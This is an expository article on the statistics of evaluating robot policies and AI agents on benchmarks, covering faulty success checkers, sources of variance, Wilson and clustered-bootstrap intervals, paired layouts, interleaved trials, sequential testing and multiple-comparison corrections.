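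One study searched for faults in the success checkers of 142 tasks from RoboTwin 2.0, RoboCasa365 and RoboDojo. A language model writes down what the instruction requires, then separately what the checker's code accepts. Where the two differ, the model sets up a situation in the simulator that the checker should misjudge and runs the original checker on it. Another model, which never sees the code, judges from pictures of the scene whether the robot did what the instruction asked. This process found 61 faults in 49 tasks, and two human annotators confirmed all of them.

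In RoboCasa365, 17 of the 18 faults gave credit for unfinished or incorrect work, while nine of the 12 faults in RoboDojo's checkers rejected valid work. One RoboDojo checker failed a robot for placing the digit 8 upside down, although it looks the same either way.

Song and colleagues then repaired the checkers and rescored the same recorded attempts, so any change in a verdict came from the repair. On RoboDojo, the score of the policy VPP rose from 30.0% to 39.1%, and the score of the leader, Rex-M1, rose from 35.5% to 40.0%. The ranking stayed the same, but the gap between the top two shrank from 5.5 points to 0.9. Most of the percentages fit 110 episodes per policy, possibly ten for each of the 11 RoboDojo tasks with a fault. If so, the repairs would change a score over all 42 tasks much less.

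The faults also affected policies differently. On RoboTwin's bell-ringing task, X-VLA's success rate fell from 95% to 20% because the policy often stopped above the bell without touching it, while LingBot-VA's success rate did not fall.

The simulator can also be wrong. When two simulated objects overlap slightly, the physics engine pushes them apart, sometimes violently. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) documents an object flying off at 21.8 metres per second in RoboTwin. On RoboDojo, 7 of 40 episodes by one policy contained such an event, and all seven failed. This doesn't show that the simulator caused the failures, since the policy might have failed anyway. Rerunning those episodes with a limit on how fast the engine separates objects would test whether it did.

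Such events can be common and still have little effect on scores. On RoboLab, the software flagged 20.7% of π0.5's episodes, but after people checked those episodes, the success rate rose only from 28.1% to 28.5%.

A suspected fault in the test needs to be checked by experiment, just like a suspected fault in the agent. Wang and colleagues had blamed the task description or the scoring for failures on five tasks, so they rewrote the descriptions to state exactly what the scorer checks and ran each task once more. Full success on all five would have raised the total for that round by more than five points, but the total rose by only 1.6. Unclear requirements were evidently not the main obstacle on most of these tasks.

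Audits of benchmarks for software agents, which work in web browsers and other programs, have found similar faults. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) checked ten benchmarks and found that seven sometimes scored success incorrectly. On one of the ten, an agent that returned only empty replies scored 38%.

Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, reviewed 150 attempts that benchmarks had marked as failures. In 10.7%, the agent had done the task but the checker had rejected it, and in another 4.7% the task itself was broken. They also had two language models judge each attempt independently. The models agreed well on whether the agent had really failed (a kappa of 0.71) but much less on which stage of its work had gone wrong (0.41), and no one reran the attempts to find out which model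 was right.

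## Variance across tasks, scenes and episodes

Repairing a faulty checker makes a benchmark score more accurate, but the score will still vary between runs because it depends on which tasks, layouts and attempts are included. Part of any gap between two agents comes from this selection. Whether the gap is meaningful depends on how much scores usually vary and which sources of variation matter for the claim.

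### Where the variation comes from

| Source | What changes | A claim that has to allow for it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance within an episode | The agent's random choices and tiny differences in contact | Any claim about a success rate |
| Layout | Positions of objects, robot and lights | "It can put this cup in this sink, wherever the cup stands" |
| Scene | The room | "It can do this in kitchens it hasn't seen" |
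| Task | The goal | "It is good at household chores" |
| Training run | Random choices during training | "This training method is better" |
| Day and operator | Wear, calibration, how people reset the objects | "Another laboratory would get the same result" |
| Grader | The line between success and failure | Any comparison of results that different people scored |

Random variation is hard to remove, even in simulation. *WorldToken* (2026), a paper on robots that learn from demonstrations, ran each of 50 policies three times on the same 1,150 episodes with the same random seeds. A policy's best and worst success rates typically differed by 1.4 percentage points, and by 4.1 at most.

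Starting conditions can affect results far more than training seeds. *Learned Bow Control on a Measured Bowed-String Model* (2026) trained a policy to draw a bow across a modelled string, repeating the training five times with different seeds and testing every version from the same ten starting conditions. The string vibrated cleanly for 77.5% of the time on average. The averages for the ten starts had a standard deviation of 19.4 points, compared with 1.3 points for the five training runs. But when results were averaged over only three starts, the standard deviation across training runs was typically about ten points.

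A test that always begins from the same layout can't reveal variance across starting layouts. D'Oro, Silwal and colleagues (2026) showed this with software agents on phones and desktop computers in *Computer Use at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They recorded a strong model's successful clicks and keystrokes and replayed them without looking at the screen. On OSWorld, where each task always starts in the same state, the replay succeeded 71.1% of the time, compared with 70.6% for the model it copied. On their own benchmark, which varies the starting state, the replay succeeded 6.9% of the time.

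For some policies, the training run is also a major source of variance. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares four training recipes on a low-cost physical arm, and Diffusion Policy was the least repeatable. With 100 demonstrations, one training seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, while another succeeded in 0 of 10 on each of two tests. With 200 demonstrations, the first seed scored 3 in 10 and the second scored 7, but the second scored only 2 when the researchers tested the same trained policy again six days later.

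If nothing had changed in those six days, a drop or rise that large between two sets of ten would still happen about 7% of the time, so it could be luck or a change in the arm. *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), a benchmark that runs on a group of low-cost arms, reports that the lighting varied, the eye-drop carton and the velcro on a cable wore down, and operators decided when to stop a failing attempt. At one station, a camera was misaligned for every policy except one.

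Graders also add variation. In *Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges*, Gläßer, Şikaroğlu and colleagues (2026) tested two mobile robots in two laboratories on opening the doors and drawers of IKEA shelves. They point out that a half-open door, or an object that the robot grasped and then dropped, can be hard to classify.

Running more episodes averages out only what varies from one episode to the next. A strict grader lowers every score, and a worn carton makes every attempt after a certain date harder. Running a thousand more episodes with the same grader and carton would make the estimate more precise without removing these biases.

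### How precise one success rate is

For a single task, with episodes that are independent and equally likely to succeed, the uncertainty follows from the binomial distribution, which also describes coin flips:

standard error = √( p × (1 − p) / n )

Here p is the success rate and n is the number of episodes. The standard error is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one. The usual 95% confidence interval, called the Wald interval, extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured rate.

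For RoboLab-120, which has ten episodes per task, Yang and colleagues warn that this interval is about 30 points either way near a success rate of 50%, and 19 points near 90%. They report totals over all tasks and advise running at least 100 episodes per task to compare policies on single tasks, which narrows the interval to about 10 and 6 points either way. The interval shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes, so ten times as many episodes make it only about three times narrower.

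The Wald interval works badly for agents that nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. Nine successes in ten give a range of 71% to 109%. Zero successes in ten give a range from 0% to 0%, as if ten failures proved that the agent could never succeed. The Wilson interval, which the statistician Edwin Wilson proposed in 1927, avoids both problems:

centre = (p + z²/2n) / (1 + z²/n)

half-width = z / (1 + z²/n) × √( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² )

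For 95% confidence, z is 1.96. The formula moves the centre of the interval towards 50%, and the shift shrinks as n grows. Nine successes in ten trials give an interval of 60% to 98%, and zero in ten gives 0% to 28%. For the second-seed policy that failed 20 times in a row, the upper end is still 16%.

D'Oro and colleagues checked both intervals by simulation, using success probabilities like those of the software agents they tested. With three attempts per setting, which they describe as typical in their field, the 95% Wald interval contained the true value only 25% of the time. The Wilson interval's coverage stayed close to 95%.

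Comparing two policies takes more episodes than evaluating one, because both success rates are uncertain. The survey *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that distinguishing a policy with a 60% success rate from one with a 70% rate takes about 356 independent trials of each, for an 80% chance of detecting the difference and a 5% risk of a false alarm.

Few physical evaluations come near that. In the pancake test by Kress-Gazit and colleagues, policy A succeeded in 15 of 18 runs and policy B in 11 of 17, a gap of 19 points. According to the survey *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), results like these leave more than a one-in-ten chance that B is the better policy. Kress-Gazit and colleagues also show that with ten times the data at the same success rates (150 of 180 runs against 110 of 170), the estimated range for the difference would no longer include zero.

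The survey also reports that the Toyota Research Institute's team runs 50 trials per task, policy and condition on hardware and 200 in simulation. Near 50% success, the 95% confidence interval extends about 14 points either way on hardware and 7 in simulation. The team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise".

### Episodes within scenes within tasks

A benchmark score averages over many tasks, and episodes of the same task are correlated rather than independent. An agent that lifts a cup on its first attempt will probably succeed on the next nine, and one that fails to thread a needle will probably keep failing. Ten episodes of one task therefore provide less information about the agent's general ability than one episode of each of ten tasks.

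The variance, which is the square of the standard error, has one term for each level:

variance of the overall mean = V_task / T + V_scene / (T × S) + V_chance / (T × S × E)

T is the number of tasks, S the number of scenes per task and E the number of episodes per scene. V_task measures how much the true success probability varies between tasks, V_scene measures how much it varies between scenes of the same task, and V_chance is the average of p(1 − p). In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) derive the two-level version for software agents that handle jobs such as retail and banking support, and note that higher levels can be added one at a time. Gläßer and colleagues derive the same formula for their physical scenes.

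An example without scenes makes the effect clear. Take an agent whose success probability averages 0.5 across tasks, with a standard deviation of 0.3. It almost always succeeds on some tasks and almost never on others. V_task is 0.3², or 0.09. V_chance is 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16, which is lower than the 0.25 of a fair coin because tasks that always succeed or always fail leave little to chance. With 40 tasks and 10 episodes each, the variance is

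0.09/40 + 0.16/400 = 0.00225 + 0.0004 = 0.00265,

and its square root is 0.051, or about 5 points.

| Design | Episodes | Standard error for tasks of this kind | Standard error for these tasks only | Standard error if all episodes were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 tasks × 10 episodes | 400 | 5.1 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 40 tasks × 100 episodes | 4,000 | 4.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 200 tasks × 2 episodes | 400 | 2.9 | 2.0 | 2.5 |

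Running ten times as many episodes on the same 40 tasks hardly improves the estimate, because it shrinks only the second term and leaves the first at 0.00225. Spreading the original 400 episodes over 200 tasks helps far more, because it cuts the first term to a fifth of that value.

The last column shows the result of treating all episodes as independent, ignoring which task each came from. With 40 tasks and 100 episodes each, the 95% interval would be about ±1.6 points, but a claim about tasks of this kind needs ±9.4. Adding more episodes of the same tasks would keep narrowing the interval while barely improving the accuracy of the estimate.

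Statisticians express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which correlation inflates the variance:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of episodes per task and ρ is the correlation between two episodes of the same task, which is 0.09/0.25 = 0.36 in the example. With ten episodes per task the design effect is 4.24, so the 400 episodes carry as much information as 94 independent ones. The 4,000 episodes are equivalent to 109 independent ones, and more repeats on those 40 tasks could not raise this above 111. The same factor of 4.24 would raise Gao and colleagues' 356 trials to about 1,500 per policy if the evaluator ran ten trials on each randomly chosen task and used separate tasks for each policy. Gao and colleagues also mention that trials can be correlated because they share a setup or an operator.

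Milletarì and Kundu illustrate the mistake of pooling attempts across tasks, using simulated results for 20 attempts at each of 20 tasks. The average success rate is 48.25% either way, but the standard error is 7.3 points if the calculation groups attempts by task and 2.5 points if it pools them.

Evo-DexBench (Cheng et al.) tests five-fingered hands on 30 tasks, each in three room arrangements with 33 or 34 episodes per arrangement, so all three terms of the formula apply. Suppose success probabilities average 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.3 between tasks and 0.15 between rooms (invented figures). The task, room and episode terms are then 0.0030, 0.00025 and 0.00005, and the standard error is 5.7 points. The choice of tasks accounts for 91% of the variance and chance within episodes for about 1%. Running only ten episodes per room would raise the standard error to 5.8 points, but the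 breakdown by camera, lighting and friction needs the extra episodes.

The formula assumes that every task has its own rooms. Evo-DexBench has six rooms, three kitchens and three studios, and many tasks share them. If one kitchen makes every task harder, averaging over tasks doesn't cancel the effect, and the scene term is larger than the formula gives. An evaluator who wants to claim that a policy works in unfamiliar kitchens has a sample of only three kitchens.

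### Fixed or sampled tasks

The standard errors of 5 points and 2 points for the same 400 episodes are both correct, but they apply to different claims. The 2-point error applies to a claim about those 40 tasks. The tasks are then fixed, so V_task drops out and only chance contributes to the error. The 5-point error applies to a claim about household chores in general. The 40 tasks are then a sample, since another designer would have picked others, so V_task has to be included.

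One argument for treating tasks as fixed is that designers choose them by hand, often for variety or difficulty, instead of drawing them at random. No list of all household chores exists to sample from. D'Oro and colleagues make this argument for the 15 phone apps in their benchmark, which they call a curated population. A leaderboard also compares agents on a published set of tasks, so the right interval for it is one that helps readers judge which agent did better on that set.

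But a laboratory that reports a higher success rate on 40 tasks usually wants readers to conclude that its robot is more capable in general, and few buyers need a robot for exactly those 40 tasks. The wider interval is the appropriate one for that conclusion, though it may still be too narrow. Milletarì and Kundu stress that independent sampling is a modelling assumption, and that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

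In RoboDojo's Memory group, the standard error can depend heavily on whether the tasks are treated as fixed or as a sample of memory tasks. DM0.5's score of 47.7 is an average over six tasks with 50 episodes each. For those six tasks alone, its standard error is at most about 1.5 points. But the task scores run from 0 to 100, with a standard deviation of 46. If the six tasks are treated as a sample of memory tasks in general, the standard error is 46/√6, or about 19 points.

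The bowing experiment has the same ambiguity in its starting conditions. The reported result is 77.5%, with a confidence interval of ±1.6 points calculated from the five training runs. That interval applies to another training run tested on the same ten starts. An interval calculated from the ten starts would be about ±14 points, and it is the relevant one for predicting how the policy would do from new starts.

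Some evaluators fix one level and sample another. *OntoPlan* (2026) tests a system that plans robot tasks on 50 tasks each for small, medium and large scenes. Its uncertainty analysis treats the tasks as a sample but keeps the equal mix of scene sizes. This is sensible because the designers chose the mix and a rerun would use it again.

### Resampling whole clusters

Real benchmarks seldom have the equal numbers that the formula assumes, so many researchers estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap. A program draws results at random with replacement, so some may appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the score, repeats this thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the scores. The method needs no formula for the variance, but researchers must choose whether to draw single episodes, which treats them as independent, or whole tasks with all their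 episodes, which preserves the correlation between episodes of the same task.

D'Oro and colleagues use a hierarchical bootstrap, which draws at every level. For each app, the program

1. draws task templates, such as "send an amount to a person";
2. for each template, draws the conditions that vary, such as the stored data, the visual theme and the starting screen;
3. for each combination, draws attempts;
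4. averages the results for the app, and then averages over the 15 apps.

The apps are fixed, so the program never resamples them. D'Oro and colleagues tested the procedure on simulated benchmarks where they knew the true score. A bootstrap that resampled only attempts produced 95% intervals that contained the true score 17% of the time. Resampling conditions as well raised this to 56%, and adding templates raised it to 95%.

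The size of that failure depends partly on their data. In about 68% of the settings they tested, the agent failed every attempt, and in the other 32% it succeeded every time. Repeated attempts at the same setting therefore hardly varied, and nearly all the uncertainty came from the choice of settings. If a robot arm dropped the same cup half the time, drawing only episodes would cause a smaller error, though the intervals would still be too narrow.

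*NavHarness* (Zhao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests a harness that lets language models steer a simulated robot to a series of goals, such as a particular dresser, and keep maps and notes between goals. It uses GOAT-Bench, a benchmark with 2,669 goals in 36 scanned buildings. The paper samples whole buildings rather than individual goals because goals in the same building share corridors and staircases, and within a tour of five to ten goals, a wrong note about one search can mislead the model in the next.

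With Claude Opus 5, the harness reached 81.5% of the goals, against 58.9% when the model started every goal without notes. Zhao and colleagues resampled the 36 buildings 5,000 times and got an interval of 19.0 to 26.3 points for the 22.6-point gain. Treating every attempt in their three runs as independent would give an interval of about 1.4 points either way instead of 3.7. Both intervals support a gain this large, but for a gain of two or three points, only the narrower one would exclude zero.

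Zhao and colleagues also report standard deviations over the three runs (0.7 points for the full harness). These are much smaller because all three runs used the same buildings. They show how much a rerun on GOAT-Bench would differ, but not how much results would vary in new buildings. For a longer test, in which the robot kept its notes over ten tours of the same house, they again used houses as the unit.

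Confidence intervals with the same label can come from different resampling procedures. *Completion at the Boundary (CaB)* (2026) describes a "hierarchical bootstrap" that resamples episodes within each task but keeps every task. This is a sound method for fixed tasks, but D'Oro and colleagues' method of the same name also covers new tasks.

*ChunkTrust* (2026) is clearer because it reports two intervals and explains what each covers. Its method for deciding how long a robot policy should move before looking again raised π0.5's success on the 50 tasks of RoboTwin 2.0 from 56.7% to 63.5%. Resampling whole tasks gives an interval of 3.8 to 10.0 points for this 6.8-point gain. Resampling matched pairs of episodes gives 5.1 to 10.1, but only on the 62% of episodes where both versions faced the same conditions. Clustering widened the interval less here than in the earlier examples because difficulty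 that both versions share largely cancels out of the difference, leaving mainly the variation in the gain between tasks. The gain was negative on nine of the 50 tasks.

A bootstrap can also estimate how often one policy would outperform another. *Measuring Asset and Scene Reconstruction Effects in Real-to-Sim Robot Evaluation* (2026) reports the share of resamples in which the policy MolmoAct2 outscored π0.5 on a physical robot. The share was 98% for a latte task, 4% for a task with blocks, and 36%, 53% and 36% for the other three tasks. Only the latte and blocks results give a confident ranking, and those two rankings are opposite. The paper leaves out a statistic on whether simulation preserves the ranking because the physical trials hadn't established one.

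Resampling clusters works poorly when there are few of them. *GraSP* (2026), which concerns software agents, resamples three runs and then the tasks within each. Three runs allow only ten different combinations, and a bootstrap over three clusters understates the variance between them by a third on average. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a simulated factory benchmark, has the same problem. Its robots work through a series of jobs without a reset, and a part left in the wrong place affects every later job, so the independent unit is the whole run, however many jobs it contains. The paper warns that estimates of this kind are unreliable with few runs. *HolidayFactory 1.0* has not yet measured how much runs differ.

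Arkhangelskiy's time-to-success curves use more information from each attempt than success rates do, but placements that share an episode or a day can still be correlated.

### Why more tasks don't always settle a ranking

In the example with 40 tasks, the remedy was to add tasks. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) shows when adding tasks stops working. It analyses about 30,000 attempts by software agents on 22 benchmarks of coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Each agent was a language model in a harness (the paper calls it a scaffold), and many models ran in more than one harness.

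Reliability here runs from 0 to 1 and is the squared correlation between the leaderboard scores and the agents' long-run average scores over all the conditions the claim covers. For claims about complete systems, meaning a particular model in a particular harness, reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994. For claims about the models themselves, whatever the harness, it fell to between 0.148 and 0.841, depending on the benchmark. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097.

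The formula for ranking models on one benchmark explains why:

reliability = V_model / ( V_model + V_model×task / T + V_model×harness / H + V_rest / (T × H) )

V_model measures the lasting differences between models, which the ranking is meant to show. V_model×task measures how far some models suit particular tasks, and V_model×harness does the same for harnesses. V_rest is everything else, including chance. T is the number of tasks and H is the number of harnesses. Difficulty that every model shares is left out because it doesn't change the order.

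Adding tasks shrinks the second and fourth terms of the denominator but does nothing to the third. With an unlimited number of tasks, reliability is still only

V_model / ( V_model + V_model×harness / H )

Most of the nine benchmarks in Hardy and colleagues' main data set had only two or three harnesses (H). If the first three variances were all 1 and V_rest were 3.3 (invented figures), two harnesses with 50 tasks each would give a reliability of 0.64, and unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.67. Four harnesses with 25 tasks each would need the same 100 attempts per model and give 0.76.

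When complete systems are ranked, the fit between model and harness is part of what the ranking is supposed to measure, so its variance moves from the error terms into the numerator of the reliability coefficient. Every remaining error term shrinks as tasks are added, and reliability can approach 1. The same data can therefore be enough to show that one system is better than another without showing that its model is better.

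Benchmarks add a similar limit, since a model can do well on one and poorly on the next. For rankings across many kinds of work, Hardy and colleagues project that spreading a fixed number of tasks over nine benchmarks would raise reliability from 0.44 to 0.75. This projection does not account for the effort of setting up each benchmark, which is modest for software but can involve new objects, new demonstrations and weeks of work for a physical robot. Their estimates of the harness effect are also uncertain because they are based on so few harnesses.

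The formulas also apply to robots, though the sizes of the variances may differ. With a VLA, the training run can take the place of the harness in the formulas. The two Diffusion Policy seeds swapped ranks between 100 and 200 demonstrations. If a recipe's results depend that much on the seed, testing one trained copy on thousands of tasks will show how good that copy is but leave the recipe's rank uncertain.

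Language models that control robots do so through a harness in the ordinary sense. On RoboDojo, a better harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score by more than twice Astra's lead over DM0.5, though this gain was measured on a smaller set of episodes. Adding RoboDojo tasks would make the ranking of each pairing of model and harness more certain, but it couldn't show whether the two language models that nearly always failed in Astra's harness would do better in one that suited them.

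## Choosing, pairing and reporting episodes

Results inevitably vary with the task, the scene and luck. Benchmark makers can keep much of that variation out of a comparison by deciding which episodes to run, whether both agents face the same ones, what order to run the trials in and when to stop.

### Scenes the agent hasn't seen

A held-out scene is one that developers couldn't use while they trained or tuned the agent. Artificial Analysis built its November 2026 test of language models around such scenes. Each model controls a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints, two three-fingered hands and a head camera. The ten tasks include loading a dishwasher and playing a melody on a toy piano. The model gets five practice episodes and keeps only its own notes and code from them. It then attempts ten new scenes, which differ in room, lighting, layout and details such as the melody.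 Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the notes and code, so the model can't use what it learns in one of these new scenes in the next.

GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 71.0 points out of 100 and succeeded in 61 of its 100 episodes. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 57.5 with 43 successes, and GPT-6.2 Sol scored 53.7 with 41. Astra's lead of 18 successes over Fable is unlikely to be luck, but Fable's lead of two over Sol is almost no evidence that Fable is better.

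The ten scenes for a task all start from the same notes, so a wrong lesson from practice would carry over into all ten. The notes play the same role as the training run does for a VLA, and only repeating the practice would show how much they affect the results. Some tasks also do little to separate the models. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, and none got any laundry into the washing machine.

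Chen and colleagues also use held-out scenes, hidden layouts meant to catch agents tuned to RoboDojo's published layouts. The check needs enough hidden episodes, because with only a few, an agent could score well below its public result without the difference being statistically significant.

### The same layouts for every agent

Once the evaluator has chosen the layouts, every agent should face the same ones. If A gets the easy kitchens and B the hard ones, the difference in their scores partly reflects the kitchens. With shared layouts, much of a hard kitchen's effect cancels out of the difference:

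variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how far the two agents succeed and fail on the same layouts. Suppose that A succeeds on 60 of 100 layouts and B on 50 (invented figures):

| | B succeeds | B fails |
|---|---|---|
| A succeeds | 45 | 15 |
| A fails | 5 | 35 |

If the agents had faced separate sets of layouts, the 10-point gap would have a standard error of 7 points, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about 16% of the time. With shared layouts, the 80 on which both agents had the same result provide no evidence about which is better. On the other 20, A won 15 times and B five times. Two equally good agents would split 20 layouts that unevenly only about 4% of the time. Sharing layouts therefore gives much stronger evidence from the same number of episodes.

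Pairing helps more when the layout has more effect on the outcome. It would not help on RoboDojo's task of swapping two T-shaped blocks, where GPT-6 Astra's results looked like coin flips.

Testing agents on the same layouts improves comparisons between them but not the estimate of any one agent's ability. Wang and colleagues ran their default harness on eight rounds of RoboDojo, with one layout of each task per round. It scored 42.4 in the first round and averaged 35.9 over all eight. Two other settings they checked also scored above their averages in the first round, so its layouts may have been easier than usual. Publishing only first-round scores would have made all three settings look too good.

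### An evaluation set built around the noisy tasks

The 2,100 episodes of the official RoboDojo test were too many to repeat for each of the 19 versions that Wang and colleagues compared. They built their set of 111 episodes in five steps:

1. They ran the default harness for eight rounds at low reasoning effort and eight at medium, taking the next layout of every task each time. That makes 672 episodes.
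2. They looked for the source of the swings between rounds. Most came from tasks where success scores 100, partial work scores at most 50, and Astra succeeded on some layouts but not others. One near miss on such a task costs at least 50 points.
3. They selected every task that fitted this description. There were 23, and they turned out to be the 23 tasks with the highest variance.
4. They gave each of these tasks four fixed layouts and each of the other 19 tasks one.
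5. They averaged over the layouts of a task before averaging over tasks, so the repeated tasks gained no extra weight.

The reason this works is that extra episodes reduce variance only where there is some to reduce. A single round of 42 episodes has a standard deviation of 4.8 points, so its variance is about 23.0. The 23 noisy tasks account for about 95% of that, or 21.9, and the other 19 tasks for 1.1. Four layouts for each noisy task therefore give

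variance = 21.9/4 + 1.1/1 ≈ 6.6,

which is a standard deviation of 2.6 points. Three layouts for every task would give 23.0/3 ≈ 7.7, or 2.8 points, with 15 more episodes.

| Design | Episodes | Standard deviation of the total |
|---|---|---|
| One layout per task | 42 | 4.8 |
| Evaluation set | 111 | 2.6 |
| Three layouts per task | 126 | 2.8 |
| Four layouts per task | 168 | 2.4 |

A team that relied on the first 42 layouts alone would have dropped two changes that raised the harness's score on all 111 episodes. Limiting motions to 20 steps lowered the score from 43.5 to 42.4 on the 42 layouts but raised it by 3.3 points on the full set. Adding gripper readings lowered it from 42.4 to 38.3 on the 42 layouts but raised it by 1.8 points on the full set, though this second gain is smaller than the noise.

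The evaluation set has weaknesses. Wang and colleagues estimated its precision from the same eight rounds they used to choose the tasks, which probably makes the set look slightly more precise than it is. Because they chose the tasks using the default harness's results, another design might be erratic on some of the 19 tasks with a single layout. Three quarters of the set's Generalization layouts are the varied kind, compared with half in the official test. The official harness, at least, scored similarly on both tests, with 29.7 on the short set and 29.0 on the full one.

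### Interleaved and blinded trials

A simulator can restore the same layout exactly, but a physical laboratory changes from week to week. Bose and Kuang (2021), in *The Importance of A/B Testing in Robotics*, measured this at Google with a simple task, moving identical foam dice from one bin to another. Two robots made about 33,000 attempts over more than five months with the same software and model. They took the last two weeks as a baseline and compared the earlier periods with it. Since nobody had deliberately changed anything, nearly all the confidence intervals for the difference should have included zero, but only one did. Someone who had tested an old model in weeks 9 and 10 and a new one in weeks 13 and 14 would have reported an improvement even if the two models were equally good.

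More attempts would only have narrowed the intervals around these false differences. The differences disappeared when Bose and Kuang instead assigned the same attempts to groups at random. Random assignment spreads the effects of worn grippers, weak batteries and afternoon sunlight evenly across the groups.

The practical lesson is to interleave agents, switching between them in random order throughout the test, as Arkhangelskiy's scheduler did with four policies. This requires rerunning the old agent every time a new one is tested against it. Bose and Kuang consider the extra runs worthwhile, since a stale baseline can invalidate the comparison. They also advise publishing the difference from the baseline, because the absolute success rate depends on laboratory conditions that week.

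Random order also makes blinding possible. An operator who doesn't know which agent is running, as in *RoboArena*, can't place the cup a little more helpfully for the agent they prefer. Blinding is harder when one agent is a language model as slow as AMP1, because its pauses reveal which agent is running. Graders could watch videos with the pauses cut out, but the operator beside the robot would still know.

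### Running the same evaluation again

The most direct way to test a benchmark's stability is to run it again and compare the scores, as Chen and colleagues did for both halves of RoboDojo.

One study checked in simulation whether the graphics card affects the result. It ran three policies on three cards of the same type, with the same layout of each task and three random seeds per card. The standard deviation across the cards was at most 0.5 percentage points for the overall success rate and 1.1 for any group's rate. If each episode's outcome had been independent on each card, the overall rate for π0.5, which succeeds about 7% of the time, would have varied by roughly two points. Most episodes therefore probably ended the same way on every card.

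In the physical half, three policies each attempted all 18 tasks in three rounds, with ten trials per task in each round, for a total of 540 trials per policy. The standard deviation between rounds was at most 1.3 points for the overall success rate and 1.2 for the score. Results on single tasks varied much more, as expected with so few trials. Chance alone would make π0.5's overall success rate vary by about two points, so there is no sign that the equipment or the people resetting it added much variation, although three rounds give only a rough estimate.

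Both checks used policies that nearly always fail, so few of their outcomes could change. π0.5 did best on the physical tasks, with a 12.8% success rate. For a policy that succeeds on about half of its 180 trials, chance could produce a standard deviation of up to 3.7 points, so the checks need repeating now that agents are much stronger.

### Stopping when the evidence suffices

Evaluators usually fix the number of trials in advance, run them all and then compare the agents. This wastes robot time when one agent is obviously better after ten trials. But stopping as soon as the difference looks significant is a mistake, because each extra test is another chance of a false positive. If an evaluator applies an ordinary 5% test at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, two identical agents will appear to differ about 14% of the time. With ten tests, the rate rises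 to about 19%.

Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, presented at the robotics conference RSS, describe a test called N-SCORE that allows a look after every trial. It works like a gambler's account that starts at 1. In each round the old and the new policy both attempt the task, and each gets a score between 0 and 1. The account then changes:

new balance = old balance × (1 + stake × (new policy's score − old policy's score))

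The software sets the stake, a number between 0 and 1, using only the results of earlier rounds. If the balance reaches 1/α, where α is the accepted risk of a false alarm, the evaluator stops and concludes that the new policy is better. For a 5% risk, the balance must reach 20. If the trials run out first, the test is inconclusive, which doesn't mean that the policies are equal.

If the new policy is no better, the balance can't be expected to grow in any round, whatever the stake. Ville's theorem then implies that the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20. Because the theorem covers the whole run, the evaluator can check the balance as often as they like.

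With a constant stake of 0.5 and outcomes scored only as success or failure, a round in which only the new policy succeeds multiplies the balance by 1.5, one in which only the old policy succeeds halves it, and a tie leaves it unchanged. Eight wins without a loss would be enough, since 1.5⁸ is 25.6.

Partial credit can make the test much faster. Suppose neither policy ever finishes a hard task, but the new one always earns 0.6 and the old one 0.3. If rounds are scored only as success or failure, every round is a tie and the test never reaches a conclusion. With partial credit and a stake of 1, the balance grows by 30% a round and passes 20 after twelve rounds.

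Snyder and colleagues tried the method on data from more than 4,500 physical and 2,000 simulated episodes. It needed up to 70% fewer episodes than tests with a fixed number of trials, and up to 50% fewer than the best sequential tests that use only success and failure. When two policies perform almost equally well, any method will use most or all of the trials.

The two scores in a round don't have to be independent, so an evaluator can give both policies the same layout and gain from pairing as well. The tasks should come in random order. Otherwise a new policy that is good at picking things up but bad at pouring could win on the picking tasks before any pouring tasks are run.

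A sequential test that stops after 25 rounds has only about five per capability group, far too few for a capability profile. Stopping early also tends to exaggerate the gap between the two policies, because a lucky run can trigger a stop. Sequential tests therefore suit a laboratory choosing between two versions of its own policy during development, but a published breakdown by capability needs a number of episodes fixed beforehand.

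### When there are many sub-scores

A 5% test has a one in 20 chance of showing a false difference on any sub-score where two agents are truly equal. With five independent sub-scores of this kind, the chance of at least one false difference is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%, and with 20 it is 64%. Wang and colleagues compare 18 alternatives with the default harness on five group scores each, which makes 90 possible differences. If none of the alternatives had any effect, four or five of the 90 would still pass a 5% test on average.

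In an invented example, two agents each attempt 100 separate episodes in each of five groups, and each succeeds in 250 of its 500 episodes. The p-value is the probability that two equally good agents would differ by at least the observed amount.

| Group | Agent A | Agent B | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 40 | 60 | 0.005 |
| Precision | 59 | 41 | 0.011 |
| Long-horizon | 58 | 42 | 0.024 |
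| Generalization | 46 | 54 | 0.26 |
| Open | 47 | 53 | 0.40 |

Without any correction, three groups pass the 5% test. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each p-value has to be below 0.01, and only Memory passes. Holm's method protects equally well against false positives and tends to miss fewer real effects. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/5, the next with 0.05/4 and so on, and stops at the first failure. Memory and Precision pass (0.011 is below 0.0125), and Long-horizon doesn't.

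The Benjamini–Hochberg method allows a greater risk of false findings. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, here to 5%, instead of the chance of making any false finding. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares them in order with limits of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. It then finds the largest p-value that is below its limit and accepts that one and all smaller ones. All three groups pass under this method.

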